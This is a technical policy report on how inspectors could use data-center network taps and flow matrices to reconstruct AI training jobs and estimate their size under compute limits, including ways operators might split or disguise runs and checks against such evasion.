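# Reconstructing AI training jobs and their size from data-center network traffic

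## What the inspector wants to know, and the network it looks at

Reconstructing AI training jobs from network traffic means using records of which machines in a data center sent data to which others, when, and how much, to estimate which machines worked together on one computation and how many there were. Cloud operators do this to find faults. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which has run on a production training platform since October 2024. This report is about how a regulator or treaty body could use the same method.

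Suppose a rule limits the size of any single training run, the process that sets an AI model's parameters (its internal numbers). Large runs occupy thousands of accelerators, chips for AI computation such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, for weeks. An inspector checking compliance visits a data center with ten thousand accelerators, whose operator may answer questions falsely or not at all. The inspector has taps on the network links that copy or log the traffic, which show which accelerators exchange data. The traffic does not include a list of jobs, which are programs that each run in step across a set of accelerators. Even an honest operator may not have such a list. On a rental platform, as Jiang and colleagues explain, the provider knows which machines each tenant rents, but a tenant can run several jobs on them and keeps the details private.

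### What a size limit requires

The usual yardstick for a run is the arithmetic it consumes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave anything smaller alone. Nobody can read FLOP off a network cable. An inspector has to build the figure up from parts:

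C = N × r × u × t

Here C is the total computation, N is the number of accelerators in the run, r is the peak speed of each, u is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and t is the run's duration. The inspector can look up r in the chip's specification and guess u from experience with similar runs. Traffic can help the inspector estimate N and t.

Meta's Llama 3 405B illustrates the formula. Jiang and colleagues report that the training run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts its utilization at 38 to 41 percent. At the H100's 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, these figures imply about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An inspector who found only half of the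 chips would have estimated half as much computation.

Before counting, the inspector must know where one job ends and the next begins, because the limit applies to a run and not to a building. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. A hall of 1,600 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. A single job using the whole hall would then have reached the size the treaty would ban, while a hundred separate jobs of 16 chips each would have only just reached the size at which it would require approval. The total computation is the same in both cases, and the electricity bill might be nearly the same.

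The inspector must find the boundaries of jobs, count the accelerators in each job, and tell one large run from many small permitted ones. The last task is the hardest because an operator can split a run to evade the rule. It also determines how burdensome the rule will be. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that some small or narrow training runs should stay legal, so monitoring has to show that only approved work is running. If states do not trust the monitoring, the paper predicts they will fall back on full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, on switching the chips off.

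A job is also not quite the same as a training run. The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as a model's first training, and a run may span several successive jobs. Other jobs only serve a finished model to its users. The inspector reconstructs jobs from traffic first, and linking those jobs to runs requires a separate argument.

### Where the idea stands in policy

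Researchers have proposed network taps for this purpose, but as of mid-November 2026 no government appears to have adopted them, and no agreement in force is known to require them inside data centers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make taps one of six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Their taps would intercept the data itself and check it against the workload the operator declared, which requires far more than a log of who sent how much to whom. They list the analysis of such data among the unsolved research problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, aim, among other things, to show that known chips are not being used for a large run. In their scheme, a data center accounts for its chips' activities until too few unexplained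 chip-hours remain for a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which include verification devices outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data center, for later comparison with declared work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU threshold relies on figures that developers report themselves, as did the American reporting rule that a 2025 executive order revoked, and that the international proposals had got no further than concepts or early negotiation. News from autumn 2026 gives no sign of a change. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the declaration that ten countries signed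 in November concerns supply chains, and a channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working.

### One server and the switches around it

Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 accelerators, helps show what a tap can record. A fast local network called NVLink connects the eight chips inside the server. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) gives its bandwidth as 3.6 terabits per second. Accelerators that share such a network form a scale-up domain. Data leaves for other servers through a network interface card (NIC). AI servers often have one NIC per accelerator, typically running at 400 gigabits per second, about a ninth of the local speed.

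Traffic inside the scale-up domain never reaches the network switches, so a tap on a switch cannot record it. Eight accelerators is now a small domain. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 in the same way, and Wang and colleagues also discuss a machine that joins 256. The larger the domain, the more of a job's communication is hidden from an inspector.

Outside the server, NICs plug into leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaf switches to one another. In an ordinary data center, all the servers in a rack share a leaf switch. Many AI clusters instead use a rail-optimized network. If the accelerators in each server are numbered 1 to 8, all those numbered 1 attach to the same leaf switches and make up rail 1, all those numbered 2 make up rail 2, and so on up to rail 8. A message from accelerator 1 in one server to accelerator 1 in another crosses only a leaf switch. A message from accelerator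 1 to accelerator 2 in another server has to go through a spine switch to reach rail 2, unless it first moves to accelerator 2 inside its own server. The traffic a tap records therefore depends on where the inspector puts it.

Large clusters usually have two separate networks. Duan and colleagues distinguish a frontend network, which handles storage, job management and model serving, from a backend network, which carries the heavy traffic of training and is the one that matters here.

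### What happens in a training step

Training repeats a cycle called the training step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), the program works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass, which produces numbers called gradients), and then it updates the parameters. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator and would take too long to train there, so engineers split the work across many. Each way of splitting it produces different network traffic.

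A training job on four of the eight-accelerator servers, 32 accelerators in all, can divide its work in three ways at once. In tensor parallelism, the eight accelerators of one server split each of a layer's large multiplications among themselves. They must constantly exchange partial results, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server. In pipeline parallelism, server 1 holds the first half of the model's layers and server 2 holds the second half. Server 1 passes its intermediate results forward to server 2, which later sends gradients back. In data parallelism, servers 3 and 4 hold a second copy of the same arrangement and work on different training examples. The two copies must combine their gradients at the end of every step so that they stay identical.

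Collectives are exchanges in which a whole group takes part. In an all-reduce, every member contributes a set of numbers and receives the sum; data parallelism uses it to combine gradients. In an all-gather, each member starts with one piece and ends with the complete set, as when accelerators reassemble the slices of a tensor-parallel layer. In a reduce-scatter, the group adds up its numbers and each member keeps one slice of the total. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce.

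A common way to perform an all-reduce is to arrange the members in a ring where each sends only to its neighbor. If N members each hold D bytes of gradients, the program cuts the data into N pieces. The pieces travel round the ring for N − 1 rounds while the members add them up, and for another N − 1 rounds while the finished sums spread. Every member sends D/N bytes per round, so its total for one all-reduce is

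2 × (N − 1) / N × D

Expert parallelism is used in mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks ("experts") and a small gate sends each fragment of text to one or a few of them. When the experts are spread over different accelerators, every accelerator has to send some of its fragments to nearly every other. This collective operation, in which each member sends a different piece of data to each other member, is called an all-to-all. Wang and colleagues analyzed a case with 128 experts on 16 eight-accelerator servers and found that, if the gate spreads the text evenly, the traffic is uniform across all the accelerators. Much of it then runs between rails.

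The 32-accelerator job has no experts, and its traffic looks different. Tensor-parallel exchange stays inside each server. Pipeline and data-parallel transfers run between accelerators with the same number in different servers, and each number has its own rail. An inspector with taps only on the switches would see eight groups of four accelerators with no traffic between the groups, although all 32 accelerators belong to one job.

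### From flow records to a graph

The inference starts from flow records, each of which logs one transfer. The records that Jiang and colleagues use contain the transfer's start time, source and destination addresses, size and duration, and the switches it passed through. Adding up the sizes for each pair of addresses over some period, such as a minute, gives a flow matrix, a table of how much data each endpoint sent to each other endpoint. An endpoint is any address at which traffic enters or leaves the network, here the NIC of one accelerator.

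Six endpoints are enough to show what follows. Each sits in a different server, and between them they run two jobs, a fact that the inspector does not know. Both jobs use data parallelism alone, combine 1 gigabyte of gradients per step by ring all-reduce, and complete four steps in the minute. One job has four members, so each member sends 2 × 3/4 × 1 = 1.5 gigabytes per step and 6 in the minute. The other has two members, and each sends 1 gigabyte per step and 4 in the minute. The inspector gets this table, in gigabytes:

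| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Drawing a line between every two endpoints that exchanged data turns the table into a communication graph. Endpoints 1, 3, 4 and 6 form a closed ring, and a single line joins 2 and 5. The ring and the pair are each a connected component, a set of endpoints that can all be reached from one another along the lines. Jiang and colleagues start from the assumption that only members of the same job exchange data. If that holds, the six endpoints are running two jobs. A job's cluster extent is the set of accelerators it uses and the size of that set. Here the extents are {1, 3, 4, 6}, with four accelerators, and {2, 5}, with two.

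Endpoints 1 and 4 belong to the same job but sent each other no traffic; they are connected only through endpoint 3 or 6. Most pairs in real jobs are like this. Wang and colleagues calculated the traffic of GPT-type models on clusters of up to 3,072 accelerators, where a flow matrix has more than nine million cells, and found that over 99 percent of the pairs carried no traffic.

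## From tapped links to a flow matrix

The six-endpoint table required a complete log of every transfer and knowledge of which accelerator sat behind each address. A real inspector starts with a cable and has to copy the packets on it, condense them into flow records, match the addresses in the records to physical accelerators, add up the bytes for each pair of accelerators over a time window, and drop the pairs that exchanged too little to matter. Each step loses information, and an operator hiding a training run can make some of the losses larger.

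### Where to tap

Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to place a tap right beside the chip, where it would have to sit on NVLink or on the chip's connection to its memory. These connections carry terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip, so adding a tap would require redesigning the hardware. A tap at the NIC, the cable or the switch has to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, and the parts there are more modular and have more open specifications. Such a tap misses traffic inside the scale-up domain, but this matters less for a flow matrix than for the content checks Baker and colleagues have in mind, because the matrix needs only evidence that two accelerators exchanged data.

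Arista (2026), a maker of network switches, counts 257,904 links in the backend network of a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If each GPU has one cable to its leaf switch, 100,000 of those links connect GPUs to switches, and the other 158,000 or so connect switches to each other. Taps on the GPUs' cables capture everything that enters or leaves a server over the backend. Every transfer then crosses two taps, the sender's and the receiver's, so the inspector should count only outgoing packets and use the incoming copies as a check. Taps between the switches would have to cover about 158,000 links, and how much of a job's traffic they capture depends on where in the cluster the operator has placed the job.

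The cheapest option is to tap only the links that carry traffic between the data center and the outside world, known as north-south traffic, as the gateway device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does. Its lead author, Cankaya, estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, that the upfront cost of north-south taps is below 0.01 percent of the data center's. But no traffic between accelerators passes through the gateway, so an inspector cannot use it to build a flow matrix. The device is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the building, but the work itself could still go ahead. The gateway paper announces a follow-up on taps for the internal, or east-west, network, which does not appear to have come out as of mid-November 2026. Cankaya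 expects that operators would have to phase in internal taps gradually.

### Copying packets, and why byte counters are not enough

The inspector can copy traffic with a passive optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in one fiber into another. The gateway design relies on splitters because they work by optics alone, so neither party has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

A switch can also copy traffic using ERSPAN (Encapsulated Remote Switch Port Analyzer), which duplicates the packets passing through a chosen port and sends the copies to a storage server. Jiang and colleagues, who reconstruct jobs from such records, note that the switch needs to copy only the relevant portion of each packet. However, the switch belongs to the operator, who could leave a port out or filter the copies. Splitters on randomly selected cables would help an inspector detect such tampering.

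Software then reads the addresses in each packet's header and groups successive packets between the same two addresses into one flow record. In the six-endpoint example, endpoint 1 sends endpoint 3 about 366,000 packets per training step if each carries 4,096 bytes of data, and the software might reduce these to a few records. The records are never perfect, and Jiang and colleagues had to allow for lost packets, packets sent twice, and flows that the monitoring system only partly collected.

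Switches also keep byte counters, running totals of the data that has passed through a port. Operators already collect these, but they are a poor substitute for tapped links when several jobs share a network. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes this problem on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s used by a single research project. The cluster has two pods, each a group of servers with its own leaf switches. One job ran on 64 servers across both pods, but the researchers had switch counters for only one pod. While another job ran on 32 servers, the traffic between servers and leaf switches in that pod swung between about 255 and 627 gigabytes per second within a few seconds, and a six-server job in the same pod inflated the figures. The researchers concluded that they could not attribute the switch counters to individual jobs, and an inspector using the same method will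 not do better. Their telemetry also had a resolution of 60 seconds, which smoothed out the short bursts typical of training.

A counter on every accelerator's port would be an improvement, but it would supply only the row and column totals of the matrix. In the six-endpoint example, endpoints 1, 3, 4 and 6 each send 6 gigabytes and receive 6. Those totals fit a single job of four accelerators, but they would be the same if 1 and 3 formed one job and 4 and 6 another, with each pair combining 1.5 gigabytes of gradients per step. With 10,000 endpoints, the inspector would have 20,000 totals from which to work out about 100 million cells. Mirrored packets provide the individual cells because every header carries the source and destination addresses. Counters remain useful for auditing the taps. If a row of the matrix adds up to much less than the port's counter, the tap has missed traffic.

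### How much sampling loses

Baker and colleagues calculate that the full traffic of one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. A flow matrix needs only the packet headers, but a 400-gigabit NIC at full speed sends about 12 million packets of 4,096 bytes every second. Keeping 64 bytes of each would still fill the drive in 21 minutes. The tap must therefore either condense packets into flow records as they pass, which takes fast hardware at every tap, or keep only a random sample.

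Suppose the tap keeps each packet with probability 1/s, independently of the others. The chance of skipping any one packet is 1 − 1/s, so the chance of skipping all n packets of a flow is

(1 − 1/s)ⁿ

which is close to e^(−n/s) when s is large. The expected number of samples is n/s.

With s = 10,000, the 6 gigabytes that endpoint 1 sent to endpoint 3, about 1.46 million packets, leave about 146 samples. The chance of missing the transfer is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Multiplying the number of samples by 10,000 and by the packet size gives the volume with a random error of about 8 percent. The 4-gigabyte transfers between endpoints 2 and 5 leave about 98 samples each, so the inspector can nearly always tell the two volumes apart. A control flow of 100 packets has a 99 percent chance of leaving no samples. A flow of 30,000 packets, or about 120 megabytes, has a 95 percent chance of leaving at least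 one.

Sampling therefore preserves the heavy traffic of training and loses the light traffic around it. An operator could try to exploit this by sending very little data between two halves of a run. At 10 megabytes a minute, the tap would miss the exchange in 78 percent of minutes. Over a day, though, it would collect about 350 samples, so only an inspector who looked at each minute separately would miss the link.

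Sampling is less useful for finding faults. In *SkeletonHunter*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a monitoring system for a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs. They rejected sampling because it can miss the links where a fault arises. They also rejected full capture, because copying traffic inside the servers' software switches slows the servers down. An inspector's taps sit outside the servers and don't slow them down.

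### Encryption, overlays and spread packets

Baker and colleagues warn that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. This is true of taps that check content, but if the accelerators encrypt only the data they exchange, the addresses and packet lengths stay readable and the flow matrix does not change. Link encryption such as MACsec also scrambles the network addresses of the sending and receiving accelerators. On a routed network, an inspector with a splitter on the cable would then see only how many bytes a NIC had exchanged with its own leaf switch, which is no more than a byte counter gives. The switch decrypts the packets, so mirroring there would still work, but the inspector would again depend on the operator's equipment. A rule could forbid link encryption on the backend or require the operator to hand over the keys. Under the gateway proposal,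 the operator stores its session keys so that a verification facility can decrypt captured traffic once the sessions are over.

Overlay networks add a second set of addresses. The cloud that Liu and colleagues describe runs customers' programs in containers, which are isolated software packages that share the physical servers. Each customer's containers have virtual addresses on a private network. To carry their traffic, the system uses VXLAN, which wraps every packet in another packet bearing the physical network's addresses. If the inspector's software reads the inner addresses, the rows of the matrix stand for containers, which are often short-lived. At peak hours the cloud creates about 2,000 containers a minute, and about half of those in jobs of up to 256 containers last less than an hour. The outer addresses are better because they belong to physical equipment that stays in place for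 months or years, but they may be too coarse. If an operator gives a whole server one outer address, the traffic of its eight accelerators falls into a single row, and the inspector has to separate it by noting which cable each packet came from.

Some newer networks also divide each accelerator's traffic among several parallel networks, called planes. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an 800-gigabit NIC has four 200-gigabit connections, each to a separate plane. No switch joins the planes, and the NIC chooses a plane for each packet based on how congested each plane is. Nvidia reports that Spectrum-X networks serve more than a million GPUs in total, though not all of them use several planes.

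A tap on one plane of four would catch about a quarter of each large transfer when the load is balanced. The 6 in the example table would become 1.5, and the pattern of empty and filled cells would stay the same. If the tap also sampled one packet in 10,000, about 37 samples of the transfer would remain. The result is worse when software assigns whole messages to planes, which Khashab and colleagues describe as common. A pair of accelerators might then send everything over an untapped plane, leaving its cell empty. Since the operator controls the software, it could arrange this for the few transfers that connect two halves of a run. The inspector would have to tap every plane, or at least choose the tapped planes without telling the operator.

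### Who vouches for the address map

Traffic alone does not identify the hardware behind an address. Jiang and colleagues' method relies on a list of GPUs and the physical layout of the cluster, both supplied by the platform's owner, who has good reason to get them right. In an inspection, this information would come from the party under suspicion.

Even an honest map of ports to GPUs is complicated. Each server in the SAKURAONE cluster has ten physical ports on its fast networks, plus a logical device that combines ports for storage. NIC 0 serves GPU 0, but NIC 4 serves GPU 3 and NIC 9 serves GPU 7. An inspector who assumed that the numbers matched would misplace five of the eight GPUs. Maps can also contain accidental errors. Arista lists incorrect cabling among the common problems of such networks, and one of the 21 faults that Konishi and colleagues recorded in three months was a misconfigured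 address.

A false map could hide a large job. The 32-accelerator job described earlier appeared on the switches as eight groups of four, linked only by occupying the same four servers. If the operator's map spread each server's NICs across eight fictitious servers, the inspector would count eight small jobs.

Two checks would make this difficult. The inspector can trace a cable from a server to its tap and confirm that the packets leaving on that cable carry the address in the map. The inspector can also pick two accelerators at random, have the operator send a known amount of data between them, and see which cell of the matrix records it. If a fraction p of the map is false, k random checks will find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 1 percent of entries false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding an error. Neither check shows which accelerator inside a server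 produced the data, because data can move between accelerators over NVLink before reaching a NIC. The map is therefore more trustworthy for servers than for individual accelerators.

The operator will also worry that a tap could be a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, that the operator scan the devices and take apart a random sample, and that physical limits cap how much data a tap can send out. The inspector would rely on tamper-evident casings.

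### The time window and the threshold

Once the records refer to physical accelerators, the inspector adds up the bytes sent between each pair over a window of time. Jiang and colleagues use a window of about a minute. The window has to cover at least one full training step, or some of the job's links will be missing. In the cloud that Liu and colleagues describe, a step typically takes about 30 seconds. Links can also be missing if the window falls too early, because the containers of a large job may take up to ten minutes to start.

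Long windows can cause the opposite problem by merging separate jobs. Suppose endpoints 2 and 5 finish their job, and the operator then assigns endpoint 5 to a new job with endpoint 3, which has also finished its earlier job. A matrix covering the whole day would contain the old ring, the old pair and the new link between 3 and 5. All six endpoints would form one connected component, although no job ever used more than four. Building many short matrices and comparing them solves this problem.

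Finally, the inspector sets a volume threshold and empties the cells below it. Monitoring software that sends a test message from every server to every other would otherwise make all the jobs in the building look connected. Sampling removes most of these stray links but not all. If endpoints 3 and 5 exchanged 100 packets of 4,096 bytes every minute for some unrelated purpose, a tap keeping one packet in 10,000 would catch one of them about 14 times a day. Each sample would scale up to an apparent transfer of 41 megabytes. A threshold of ten samples per minute, or about 410 megabytes, would remove the stray link and keep the 4-gigabyte transfers, which have 98 samples each.

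The same threshold would also remove the link carrying only 10 megabytes a minute that an operator might use to join two halves of a run. Adding up a whole day of samples would make that link distinguishable, with about 350 samples against the stray link's 14, but only if the accelerators kept the same jobs all day.

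## The traffic pattern of a training job

The filled cells of a flow matrix depend on choices engineers make before a run starts, such as how many accelerators share each layer and how many copies of the model train side by side. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT model with 39 billion parameters on 64 accelerators in two configurations and measured the traffic between every pair. They found that the configuration alone determined which pairs exchanged data, so they could draw the matrix without running the model. To work backwards from the matrix to the job, an inspector needs to know what traffic pattern each kind of parallelism produces.

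### The links each kind of parallelism creates

In data parallelism, a ring all-reduce among n accelerators creates n links. Some libraries instead use a tree with n − 1 links, in which members pass partial sums up to a root and the root sends the total back down. Either shape puts all the members in one connected component.

Pipeline parallelism connects accelerators in a chain. Li and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which accelerator 5 of one stage exchanges data only with accelerator 5 of the stages before and after it. They also measured light traffic between the first and last stages, which closes the chain into a loop. These two stages exchange data to combine gradients for the embedding table (the part of the model that turns text into numbers).

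Tensor parallelism moves far more data than the other two, but little of it normally reaches the switches. Expert parallelism can link every member of a group to every other member.

| Parallelism | Shape | Links among n members | On the switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Ring or tree | n or n − 1 | Yes, if the group spans servers |
| Pipeline | Chain | n − 1 | Yes, if the stages span servers |
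| Expert | Every pair | up to n(n − 1)/2 | Yes, unless the group fits in one domain |
| Tensor | Ring or similar | about n | Usually not |

### A job of 512 accelerators

Liu and colleagues illustrate their monitoring system with a job that trains a dense model (not a mixture of experts) on 512 accelerators in 64 servers. The job uses tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, each with a degree of eight. If the servers are laid out in an eight-by-eight grid, each column is a pipeline stage and each row is a complete copy of the model. The eight accelerators in each server form a tensor-parallel group, and each is on a different rail.

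Accelerator 3 in the server at stage 4 of copy 2, for example, combines its gradients with accelerator 3 in each of the seven other servers at stage 4, because all eight hold the same slice of the same layers. It also exchanges data with its counterparts at stages 3 and 5 of copy 2, so it has at most 7 + 2 = 9 partners on the network. Liu and colleagues' monitor starts with 64 probe targets for each accelerator, which is everything in its rail, and 55 of them turn out to be unnecessary.

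Liu and colleagues count partners, and the number of links follows by arithmetic. If every all-reduce runs as a ring, each rail has eight rings of eight links, one per stage, and eight chains of seven links, one per copy:

8 × 8 + 8 × 7 = 64 + 56 = 120

The eight rails have 960 links in total. The 512 accelerators form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 possible pairs, so about 0.7 percent of the pairs carry traffic. With rings, no accelerator has more than four partners. If each accelerator instead exchanged gradients directly with all seven others in its group, the total would rise to 2,240 links, still 1.7 percent of the pairs.

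### One job in eight pieces

Each of the 960 links joins two accelerators on the same rail, as every link did in the smaller 32-accelerator job. Within a rail, the rings connect the copies of the model and the chains connect the stages, so the rail's 64 accelerators form one connected component. An inspector who treated each component as a job would therefore report eight jobs of 64 accelerators.

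That error would matter under a size limit. If the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as the draft treaty assumes, 512 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days, while 64 H100s would need about six months.

The split does not depend on this layout. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual communication libraries automatically replace any transfer between rails with a move over NVLink and a transfer within one rail. Wang and colleagues note that Nvidia's library, NCCL, includes this feature as PXN.

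Collectives that span several servers can avoid crossing rails in the same way. In the hierarchical all-gather that Wang and colleagues analyze, a group occupies y scale-up domains with x accelerators in each, and the complete result has size D. The accelerators on each rail first gather one another's pieces over the network, and then each domain completes the set locally. Each accelerator receives

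(y − 1) × D / (x × y) over the network, and (x − 1) × D / x inside its domain.

With four servers of eight accelerators and a result of 1 gigabyte, each accelerator receives 94 megabytes over the network and 875 megabytes over NVLink. Even a job that uses only data parallelism across all 32 accelerators can therefore appear as eight separate groups of four.

Larger scale-up domains produce more and smaller pieces. Wang and colleagues also calculated the traffic of a trillion-parameter model on 4,096 accelerators in 16 machines, each connecting 256 accelerators internally. About 98 percent of the all-reduce traffic stayed inside the machines, and the rest stayed within rails. The design has 256 rails, each with only 16 of the job's accelerators, so the taps would show at least 256 pieces.

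The layout also determines which links are visible. Li and colleagues describe a 32-accelerator job on four servers, with two-way tensor parallelism, four-way data parallelism and four pipeline stages. Each server holds one stage, including all four copies of it, so the gradients never leave the server. The switches carry only the traffic of eight pipeline chains of four accelerators, with 24 links in total. An inspector would have to find the job from this pipeline traffic, which is the lightest it produces.

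### How much data the links carry

The 2023 Rail-only study by Wang and colleagues was an early calculation of these volumes, based on model settings rather than a running cluster. It estimated that when training a GPT model with a trillion parameters, a pair of accelerators exchanges about 300 gigabytes per step if they are in the same server and about 6 gigabytes if they are in different servers. It also found that none of the traffic between servers needs a spine switch. Li and colleagues measured an even larger imbalance across GPT models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, where tensor parallelism produced more than 99 percent of all traffic.

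*MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) describes a system that moves jobs between servers to relieve congestion. It gives newer figures on the traffic of one training step for two models, each on 128 accelerators with eight-way tensor, four-way data and four-way pipeline parallelism.

| Traffic in one step | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor (inside servers) | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB |
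| Data (network) | 840 GB | 2.1 TB |
| Pipeline (network) | 48 GB | 72 GB |

Taps on the switches would record about 2 percent of the Llama traffic and 3 percent of the GPT-3 traffic. Nearly all of the recorded traffic would come from data parallelism. According to the paper, data parallelism moves 29.4 times as much data as pipeline parallelism for GPT-3. For Llama, the paper's text puts the ratio at 7.5, but the volumes in its table give 17.5.

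The ring formula is consistent with the table. Each accelerator holds 1/32 of Llama's 70 billion parameters, about 4.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It sends 2 × 3/4 times that amount, or about 6.6 gigabytes, so 128 accelerators send 840 gigabytes in total.

Dividing the totals by the number of links gives about 6.6 gigabytes for each Llama data-parallel link and 0.5 for each pipeline link, a ratio of 13. For GPT-3 the ratio is about 22. An inspector who set the volume threshold at a tenth of the heaviest link would therefore discard all the pipeline links in both jobs. In the 512-accelerator example, the same threshold would leave 64 rings of eight accelerators instead of eight pieces of 64. The ratio falls as the batch grows, because pipeline traffic increases with the amount of text in each step while the gradients stay the same size.

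Newer models put more traffic on the network. *ChipLight* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the training of Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 1,024 devices. Tensor parallelism again produced the most traffic, followed closely by expert and context parallelism, with data and pipeline parallelism last. Context parallelism splits a long text among accelerators, which pass pieces of it around a ring. The order of expert and context parallelism changed with the length of the text, as did the order of data and pipeline parallelism. The simulated traffic matrix was still sparse because the software used ring algorithms, so most devices exchanged data only with their neighbors in a ring.

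### Mixture-of-experts models

*MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports traffic measurements from training Mixtral 8×7B on 128 accelerators in a production data center with a rail-optimized network. Tensor parallelism produced 60 percent of the traffic and expert parallelism 30 percent. For two other models, whose experts each fit on one accelerator, expert parallelism produced more than 80 percent of the traffic. Expert traffic stayed within each pipeline stage because a layer's experts serve only that layer. The Mixtral job had four stages, so its traffic matrix consists of four dense blocks of 32 accelerators, with pipeline traffic between them.

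The studies disagree about how evenly the traffic fills those blocks. Li and colleagues found that it became more uniform as training of a small model progressed, because the gate learns to spread text evenly among the experts. Liao and colleagues also saw the experts' total loads converge, but heavy traffic still ran between only a few pairs, and the pairs changed from one step to the next. *Scheduling Parallel Optical Circuit Switches for AI Training* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a dense traffic matrix, measured on a 57-billion-parameter Qwen model running on 64 accelerators. The disagreement matters less when an inspector looks at a minute of traffic, which may cover several steps, because a pair that is quiet in one step can be busy in the next.

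Li and colleagues also identified a pattern that helps distinguish expert traffic from ring traffic. Each expert layer performs four all-to-all exchanges per step. The second reverses the first, and the backward pass repeats both. If accelerators exchange data directly, accelerator 1 therefore sends as much to accelerator 2 over a step as it receives from it. In the six-endpoint table, by contrast, endpoint 1 sent 6 gigabytes to endpoint 3 and received nothing from it.

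A direct all-to-all would join the rails, making the whole job one component. This would make the inspector's work much easier, but current software often avoids direct exchange. DeepSeek's library for expert traffic, DeepEP, sends data bound for another server to the accelerator in the same position there, which forwards it over NVLink. *Ofan* (2026), a study of network load balancing, applies this scheme to text routing recorded from Qwen3-235B, with 128 experts on 128 accelerators in 16 servers. Each accelerator then has 15 network partners, all on its own rail, compared with up to 120 under direct exchange. There are 120 links per rail and 960 in total, compared with 7,680 under direct exchange, and the job again appears as eight pieces. Each accelerator sends an average of 492 megabytes for one layer's exchange, and the busiest receives 1.48 times the mean.

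Keeping the traffic within rails slows it only slightly. Wang and colleagues calculated that all-to-all traffic routed this way, on a network with no spine switches, would take 8.2 to 11.2 percent longer. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a different change, made to speed up training. The developers replaced the all-to-all across servers with an all-gather between servers, after which each server keeps only the data its own experts need and redistributes it locally. This raised training throughput by about 15 percent in a job with experts spread over 16 devices. An all-gather can run as rings within rails, and in that case the traffic would not contain the dense exchange that an inspector might look for.

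Expert traffic can also stay off the data-center switches entirely. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over 64 accelerators, the exchange between them takes 40 to 60 percent of training time on eight-accelerator servers before optimization. It takes about 20 percent on an NVL72 rack, because all 64 accelerators fit inside one scale-up domain.

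Dense exchange alone does not prove that a job is training. In *SigmaTrace*, Baydamirli and Unat (2026) traced a mixture-of-experts model that was answering requests and found heavy expert traffic between servers, with an imbalance of 2.13 times. Inference has no gradients to combine, so it lacks the all-reduce rings of data parallelism. Their work also shows an advantage of taps outside the server. Some accelerators now start network transfers themselves, which most monitoring software on the host cannot see, but the packets still leave through a NIC.

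### Aggregation inside switches

A switch can take over part of an all-reduce. The accelerators send it their gradients, and the switch adds them up and returns the sum. Nvidia sells this capability as SHARP. *EPIC* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) specifies an equivalent for ordinary Ethernet, which sped up training by up to 1.38 times on prototype hardware.

This design arranges each group as a tree, with accelerators as the leaves and switches as the inner nodes. The software on each server opens connections to a nearby switch instead of another accelerator. The cells that a ring would have filled in the flow matrix are therefore empty, and the traffic appears in new rows and columns for the switches. If the inspector drops those rows and columns because switches are not accelerators, the 512-accelerator job loses all its rings, leaving 64 pipeline chains of eight. If the inspector keeps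 them, jobs that share a switch become connected through it.

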